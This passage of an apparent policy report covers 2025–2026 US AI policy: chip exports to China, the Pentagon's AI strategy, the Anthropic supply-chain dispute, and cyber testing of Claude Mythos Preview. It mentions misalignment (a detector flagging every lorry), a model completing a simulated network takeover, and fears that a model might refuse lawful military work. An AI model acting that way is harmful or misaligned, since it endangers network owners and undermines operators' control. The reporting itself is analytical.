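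The November 2026 elections strengthened the states' position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and increased their governorships to 30. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll is only weak evidence that voters wanted rules for frontier models, because the question combined AI with data centres and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

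On 19 November Trahan released an outline of changes that would turn the FRONTIER Act's pre-emption into a "floor", so that federal law would displace weaker state laws but states could keep or pass stronger ones. She also planned new disclosure and audit duties for companies that use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she might go ahead without him.

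A floor would guarantee some protection everywhere, but it would not give companies the single rulebook they had asked for. It would also be hard to enact, because even with their new majority, Senate Democrats would be four votes short of the 60 they usually need to end debate, and Trump could veto any bill Congress passed.

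## Chip exports and what winning means

When US officials argued against state AI laws, they treated winning the race with China as a goal that needed no explanation. Their decisions about chips suggest that they disagree about what winning means. Since January 2025, officials have cited the race both as a reason to keep advanced AI chips from China and as a reason to sell them to China.

Export controls, the legal limits on selling technology abroad, may be Washington's strongest means of slowing Chinese developers, because those developers depend heavily on American hardware. The controls are also among the few binding rules on the AI industry that the Trump administration has kept.

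### Four definitions of winning

People who talk about the race may mean any of four things, and each leads to a different view of chip sales.

| Definition | What would count as winning | Can anyone measure it? | What it suggests about selling chips to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most capable model | An American model does best on tests of ability | Fairly well, though the leader can change within months | Refuse, because Chinese developers would use the chips to train competing models |
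| The largest share of world use | Most of the world runs AI on American chips, models and applications | Only roughly | Sell, if buyers would otherwise choose Chinese chips |
| Military advantage | AI helps American forces deter or defeat a rival | Poorly in peacetime | Refuse chips that would help the Chinese military |
| The first superintelligence | An American developer is first to build an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain | Not in advance, and researchers have no agreed test for it | Refuse, if computing power decides who gets there first |

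Krishnan gave the clearest official definition of winning in September 2025. He told a conference that the race was about getting most of the world to use the American AI stack and that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. Four months later, Kratsios told Congress that the American stack could become "the dominant stack worldwide", The Siasat Daily reported.

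Krishnan suggested measuring market share by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Axios notes that this would be hard to do, especially for Chinese systems. Even if every token could be counted, it is unclear whether Krishnan would score two cases in America's favor. Chinese companies rent American chips in Southeast Asia to train Chinese models. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building its latest product on a Chinese open-source model, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*.

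Anthropic's Dario Amodei objected at the same conference that chip sales to China are self-defeating even if market share is the goal, because Chinese companies can use the chips, including older ones, to improve models that compete with American models. Krishnan replied that the sales slow Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei by taking revenue from them. Both could be right, because Nvidia can gain customers for its chips while Anthropic loses customers for its models.

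Members of Congress who oppose the sales are often concerned about military advantage. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, cited a 2018 law that made it US policy to restrict exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" (Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*). Officials can use this standard to judge a sale, but not to determine which country is ahead.

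The race has a finish line only if winning means building the first superintelligence. Officials who believe it does have a strong reason to cut safety testing short, although a country that built a superintelligence and lost control of it would not have won. There is much less reason to hurry under Krishnan's metric, because customers can keep changing suppliers for decades.

### From the diffusion rule to the H20, 2025

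On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his officials announced their broadest limits on chip exports. The "diffusion rule" required a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Multiple Rules Targeting Technology Sector*, the rule exempted shipments to 18 allies and partners, and small orders from customers in most other countries. It also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

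Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would keep the most advanced AI away from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that foreign buyers could obtain large clusters of chips if they agreed to specific safety and security measures. Biden was therefore using access to American chips to spread safeguards abroad. Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice president, replied that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would control technology already found in gaming computers.

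On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced it would withdraw the rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, said Biden had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (BIS's *News and Updates*). This objection makes most sense if winning means market share, because a country that cannot get American chips may buy Chinese ones.

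BIS left the older controls on China in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules.

The administration was less consistent about the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China after Biden banned exports of its better ones there. Trump's officials stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, along with sales of AMD's MI308. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, had supported the ban. In a letter to Lutnick, he wrote that the H20 "significantly outperforms anything Chinese chipmakers like Huawei can currently produce", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. He proposed a moving limit on exported chips, set just above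 the best chip China could make in quantity.

In August the government agreed to license the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Axios sees a conflict with the goal of market share, since the payments leave American chipmakers with less to invest. The payments don't resolve the military objection either, because Nvidia paying the Treasury doesn't make a chip any less useful to the Chinese army.

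Other decisions that year were more consistent with each other. On 29 August, BIS ended licence-free exports of chipmaking equipment to foreign-owned factories in China and said it did not intend to license exports that would expand the factories' capacity or upgrade their technology. Selling China finished chips while restricting the tools to make them makes sense if the aim is to keep China as a customer.

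### The opening to the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second-most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25 percent cut. Eight months earlier, his administration had considered a slower Nvidia chip, the H20, too dangerous to sell to China. By the government's measure of processing power, the H200 roughly equals the older H100, which Tom's Hardware describes as 3.3 to 6.7 times faster than the H20. Trump said the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so help American firms stay ahead of Chinese chipmakers, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025).

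BIS set out the terms in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such licences, but would now consider each application if the exporter certified, among other things, that:

- sales to China would not delay orders from American customers
- total shipments to China and Macau would be no more than 50 percent of shipments of the same product to customers in the United States
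- the Chinese buyer would screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote users
- an independent American laboratory would check the chips' performance before they left the country

The government raised tariffs on chips with the same performance at about the same time, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes.

The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale. No federal rule at the time required such an independent test before an American company released an AI model. Officials could not simply copy the procedure for models, because checking a chip's speed is much easier than finding out whether a model could help someone make a weapon. But they were evidently willing to impose independent testing on American companies when they worried about what a rival would receive.

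Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the figures in November, including 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four companies as linked to the Chinese military.

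Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips were for such companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). His criticism is strongest for Tencent, which had been on the list since January 2025. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) reports that the other three were not on the list when officials approved their licences, apart from a brief listing in February that the Pentagon withdrew.

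Most of the approved chips probably never arrived. Nvidia had delivered none by May 2026, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, then stopped shipping. If each chip cost $30,000, Nvidia sold about 80,000 in that period, less than a tenth of the number approved.

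### The American AI Exports Program

Trump's officials have pursued market share more directly in the rest of the world through the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320. Under the order, officials invite groups of companies to propose packages that cover the whole AI stack and its security, and offer federal financing and diplomatic support to the ones they select. In January 2026, Kratsios still described the programme as something the administration planned to launch. He said its purpose was to supply partners and allies with trusted American systems, so that Chinese technology would not become the default.

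The diffusion rule and the exports programme are both based on the fact that other countries want American chips. Biden's officials rationed the chips and attached conditions to large purchases. Trump's officials want foreign governments to buy as much of the American AI stack as possible, because they expect a country whose hospitals and ministries rely on it to be slow to switch.

The United Arab Emirates has benefited from this approach. On 10 July 2026, BIS allowed the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence, citing the country's military partnership with the United States, its commitment to stop chips being diverted, and its promise to invest in American data centres. BIS's announcement mentioned no condition on testing the models built there. Meeks had objected to earlier sales to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia because of their close relations with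 China. His objection shows that one sale can count as both a gain in market share and a military risk.

### The memo on copied models

Anyone who can use a model can also try to copy it, so wide use abroad can threaten a lead in capability. On 23 April 2026, Kratsios issued a White House memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American frontier models. He claimed the entities used tens of thousands of surrogate accounts to avoid detection (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*).

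The technique is called distillation. A developer puts a large number of questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic complains that competitors can use it to acquire another company's capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost.

Kratsios planned for the government to tell American companies about attempts at copying, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them for detecting and blocking it, and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill that would allow sanctions on those responsible. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Semafor described the memo, which came weeks before Trump was due to visit Beijing, as a serious escalation.

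OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have a commercial interest in the matter, had made similar accusations in February. But officials continued to make the charge too. In July Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

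Kratsios also made a safety argument in the memo, writing that the copiers can "deliberately strip security protocols" from the new models. If so, a safeguard on an American model protects people only until someone reproduces the model without it. This is a good reason both to prevent copying and to test the original for dangerous abilities, since a copy may inherit them. The memo's planned responses deal only with the copying.

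### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies also found they could use American chips without importing them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres in those countries rented computing power to Chinese customers, which appeared to be legal.

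On 19 November 2026, BIS published a rule to stop this, according to its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. The rule applies to data centres anywhere that give substantial computing power to a company with headquarters or a parent company in China, Russia or another country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to such a data centre needs a licence. Data centres already providing this computing power had 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

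The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it processes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives this as about 750 H100 or H200 chips. A rough calculation shows what a company could do with them:

1. For calculations with 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second.
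2. At 40 percent efficiency, which is a reasonable assumption for training, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^17 useful operations per second.
3. A model trained with 10^26 operations would therefore take about 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or more than ten years.

The rule lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power at one site for small projects, but far too little to train a frontier model. They could not easily avoid the limit by spreading the work across several sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

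The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and to the four Southeast Asian countries, with an exception for American companies that report on their use. In the same document, Trump's officials formally repealed the diffusion rule, Biden's worldwide licensing system, and introduced a narrower worldwide control of their own. Suppliers and data centres now have to find out who owns their customers, but not whether a customer's model is dangerous.

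BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as evidence that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service. The administration therefore seems to disagree about chips internally as well as with its critics.

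### Do sales keep China dependent?

Krishnan's and Trump's case for sales has four steps:

1. Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips and the software that comes with them.
2. If they can buy those chips, they will spend less on Huawei's.
3. With less revenue, Huawei will improve more slowly.
4. China will therefore go on relying on a supply that Washington can cut off.

The first step is well supported. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, said in November 2026 that Chinese developers still told him they preferred Nvidia (Pak 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). Supporters of sales are also right that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that these chipmakers now "have the whole Chinese market".

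The second step is much weaker. Triolo also said Chinese chipmakers had been unable to keep up with demand. As long as they can sell everything they make, an imported H200 mostly adds to China's computing power and takes little business from Huawei.

The fourth step depends on Beijing as well as Washington. In September 2025, China's government told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and it did not allow H200 sales until mid-2026. A government that wants independence can limit purchases whenever it likes. Washington's repeated policy changes also give Chinese companies good reason to find another supplier.

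### Does a ban keep China short of chips?

Moolenaar argued in December 2025 that "aggregate computing power" would drive AI progress, so the number of chips matters as well as their quality. In July he had compared the 200,000 Ascend 910B processors that Huawei's manufacturer was expected to produce in 2025 with the more than 14 million AI processors that American companies planned to deploy. He also disputed that Huawei was catching up, writing that its reported gains came from a chip obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies (Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*).

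Smuggling is the main problem for his side. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found that remote access supplied a quarter of the total. ChinaTechNews' commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) cites both figures. Nobody can count smuggled chips precisely, but investigators have found some. Nvidia's B300 chips, which are newer than the H200, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

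These leaks weaken the ban but don't make it useless. If Epoch's estimate is right, China had the equivalent of about two million H100s. The 879,000 chips approved in six months would have raised that by more than 40 percent and outnumbered all the smuggled chips. Chinese developers also get less computing power for their money because smugglers and foreign companies that rent out chips charge for their services.

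For 2025 and 2026, the critics have the better evidence, because China was short of chips and legal sales would have relieved the shortage. But Triolo thinks Chinese chipmakers may begin to meet demand in 2027, and an Nvidia chip sold after that would be more likely to replace a Chinese one, as Krishnan expects. The right policy depends partly on how long the race will last. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years should want to withhold chips now, even if that makes Huawei stronger in 2035, while someone who expects decades of commercial competition has more reason to worry about Huawei.

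## The Pentagon's AI strategy, January 2026

For the Pentagon, winning the race means military advantage. In a six-page strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026, Hegseth told senior commanders to build an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.

Hegseth launched the strategy three days later at Starbase, the SpaceX launch site in Texas, where Elon Musk hosted him. The United States "must win the strategic competition for 21st century technological supremacy", he said, according to Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI*. He blamed a "risk-averse culture" for keeping the best equipment from American troops. DefenseScoop quotes him calling overly slow innovation "a dangerous game with potentially fatal consequences".

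### "Speed wins" and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that he expected countries to keep racing one another in military AI for years, and concluded that "speed wins". Two sentences later he told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

In AI research, alignment is the degree to which a system does what its designers and operators intend. A misaligned system can run without a fault and still do the wrong thing. For example, a program rewarded for finding enemy vehicles in drone footage may learn to flag every lorry. Hegseth does not define the word, but the research meaning fits better because he was writing about the risks of fielding AI. He may instead have meant it in the office sense of getting everyone to agree. If he meant the research sense, he was telling the department to field systems before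 it is sure they will do what commanders want.

The claim is partly right. Nobody knows how to build a perfectly aligned system, so a military that waited for one would wait indefinitely. But it matters how imperfect a system may be and for which job, and Hegseth set no limit on either. In Paris, Vance had assumed, without saying so, that safety rules do more harm than good. Hegseth stated a military version of that assumption outright but offered no evidence for it.

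### What the memorandum orders

Hegseth named seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single accountable leader. The leaders had to report progress every month and demonstrate something to users within six months.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for work from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it |
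| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Improve simulations of combat with AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replace fixed methods of deterrence with pressure that changes as events do |
| GenAI.mil | Office | Give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Office | Build AI agents for administrative work |

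He also set deadlines for the rest of the department:

- Within 30 days, every service, combatant command and defence agency had to name at least three more projects to speed up.
- Suppliers would have to make their newest models available to the military within 30 days of public release.
- Within 90 days, officials had to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", to keep out models with ideological "tuning".
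- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services had to include standard language permitting "any lawful use".

Hegseth said officials should eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, contracting, and hiring. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials were to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

He also required project leaders to report on speed of deployment, and based future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. He did not ask for a count of errors or accidents. A leader who paused a tool for a month to fix it would therefore score worse on speed and use, even if the pause was wise.

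At Starbase, Hegseth confirmed that the department would adopt Musk's Grok (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit*, 2026). At the time, Grok faced a global backlash because users could make sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent. The images showed how weak the safeguards on a leading commercial model could be.

### The dispute with Anthropic

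AI companies usually attach usage policies to their models, and Hegseth wanted models free of any policy that might limit lawful military work. Anthropic's Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks. The department had started using it in March 2025 under a policy written for government, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of the company's court petition, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In September 2025 the department asked for "all lawful uses", and the January 2026 strategy extended that demand to every AI supplier.

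Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except two. It would not let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force.

The department replied that a private supplier should not decide which lawful missions the military may carry out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a radio station. Thayer (2026) defended the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to one that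 "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a tool that missions depend on. That worry is reasonable, since a model that refused an order during an operation could get soldiers killed.

Parnell's assurance did not settle the matter, partly because the two sides may have meant different things by "autonomous weapons." Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people disagree about what the term means. For example, if a soldier launched a drone that then picked its own target, a human would have been involved, so the department could keep Parnell's promise and still cross Anthropic's line.

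Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to make Anthropic supply its technology. Days later, on 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million. It could also lose other customers, because Hegseth forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, "even if unrelated to the military", in the words of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

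### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| Date (2026) | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocked the designation |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the designation under the second statute |
| 27 August | California | Permanently blocked the first designation |
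| 25 September | Washington, D.C. | Upheld the second, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, but that its broader measures were "illegal and baseless". MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found Anthropic had no backdoor into models running on national-security systems. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had just tried to compel the company to work for them and were still discussing its new Mythos model for sensitive tasks. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran when she issued her first ruling in March.

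A federal court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the department "reasonably feared" that the company might change the model to stop it doing work the contract allowed, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Katsas also considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The ruling therefore leaves Hegseth largely free to make his own judgments about speed and alignment.

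Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. In late 2026 the Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The Washington ruling did not bar other agencies from using it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading would cover almost any government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

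The department has good reason to want suppliers who cannot switch off a tool in wartime, and it could have met that need by buying from another company. It had a much weaker case for cutting Anthropic off from contractors' civilian business, which the Washington ruling does not cover. Other AI companies now have reason to think keeping a safety limit could lose them more than a single contract.

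### What Directive 3000.09 still requires

Trump applied the same demand to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum replaced Biden's 2024 national security memorandum.

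But Trump also required AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He defined steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. He ordered research on it and gave officials 120 days to propose standard testing methods, but did not specify how well a system must do in the tests. Still, five months after Hegseth had accepted imperfect alignment, Trump required a form of alignment, arguing that weapons must respect the chain of command.

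If a contract permits any lawful use, the remaining limits are the law and the department's own rules. The most important of those rules for weapons is Directive 3000.09. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, officials must review autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to check that their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

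The directive neither bans weapons that select their own targets nor requires a person to approve each strike. "Appropriate" could mean a soldier confirming every shot, or a commander deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. Campaigners want a stricter standard, "meaningful human control".

The directive is also easier to change than a law. Because it is a department policy, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive it, though he did not mention it in January. Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated version and told him to review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that this could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. An update could also tighten the directive, since Trump wanted it to ensure the "deliberate adoption"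 of systems that respect the chain of command.

Military planners already expect people to make fewer of the decisions. The Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets, revised in April 2026 but not published, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but also warns against relying on AI without human oversight. In June, a Pentagon official told reporters that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

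On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer would lead. He said war was changing faster "than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command is still a proposal, with a target date of 1 October 2027 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). On 2 December Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's planners had set themselves deadlines.

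### When delay costs more than a faulty system

Hegseth is often right about office work. Suppose an AI assistant saves 100,000 employees an hour a week each, and each employee uses it to draft ten documents a week. If one document in a thousand contains a serious error that takes two hours to fix, fixing the errors takes 2,000 hours a week, while the tool saves 100,000. Waiting a month to remove every error would lose about 400,000 hours to save 8,000. Someone can also catch most of the errors before they do harm.

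The same error rate has more serious consequences in a weapon that selects targets. One mistake in a thousand strikes could kill a busload of civilians, and fixing the software afterward would not undo those deaths. One soldier's confusion usually doesn't affect other soldiers, but every copy of a model shares the same flaw, so its mistakes can multiply.

Soldiers make mistakes too, so delaying a weapon that errs less often than they do could lead to more deaths. But the department can learn a weapon's error rate only by testing it, and until then nobody can know whether delaying the weapon is riskier than using it. New models make this harder to judge, since good results for one version may not hold for the version that replaces it a month later.

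Among weapons, defence against drones is Hegseth's best example. Drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, and an unprotected base may lose people while officials review the paperwork. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. If tests point to low or manageable risk, troops can use a system while officials complete the documents. This rule is better than the one in the January strategy because officials compare the two risks for each system and still have to test it.

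Since 8 September 2026, the department's developers have had to treat code written by AI as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule is more specific about human approval of those changes than Directive 3000.09 is about human approval of the targets a weapon selects.

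## The June 2026 order on testing advanced models

In April 2026, three months after Hegseth told the Pentagon that "speed wins", Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it would not release to the public. The model could find flaws in major operating systems and applications and exploit them without human help. Less than two months later, Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government examine such models before release. He had revoked Biden's safety order, but now brought testing back as a defence against hackers.

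### What Mythos Preview could do

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and called it "a step up over previous frontier models" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, according to The Decoder. A month later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

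The AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures how fast these abilities are growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later substantially exceeded both trends. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* cautions that two models may not amount to a new trend.

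Some observers thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. That is a fair reason to doubt the more alarming predictions. But if GPT-5.5 was about as good, two companies had reached this level within weeks of each other, which gave officials more reason to expect foreign developers to follow soon.

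Bankers did much to persuade the administration. They warned that advanced models could leave critical systems vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve's payment networks, according to Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*. One of those networks, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first three months of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all of its traffic. In April, Treasury Secretary Bessent met Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, and the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos. Officials who distrusted AI safety campaigners could hardly dismiss the bankers as anti-business.

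### The order Trump postponed

By early May the administration was considering requiring the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department then announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a "sharp change" from putting rapid innovation first to beat China. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to share Mythos Preview with 70 organisations beyond the 50 already using it to fix their software, as *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports.

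Officials meanwhile drafted an executive order on voluntary reviews of models before release. In one outline, they asked for 90 days of access before a model's public release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) cites a New York Times report that gave a range of 14 to 90 days.

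Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, at a ceremony with the heads of AI companies, but called it off a few hours before. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). He worried that oversight could become a "blocker". Hegseth had used the same word in January for obstacles that included testing requirements.

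Trump did not say which provisions he disliked. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) cites a Semafor report that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, had pushed against the order. Industry advocates feared that reviews would cut profits by slowing releases or forcing companies to change their models. Trump's concern for the US lead in AI and the companies' concern for their profits were both reasons to oppose the order, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

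His stated reason doesn't fit a voluntary order well, because a company that thought 90 days would make it lose the lead could have refused to take part. The objection makes more sense if companies would find it hard to refuse a government request, and events in June suggested they would.

### What he signed

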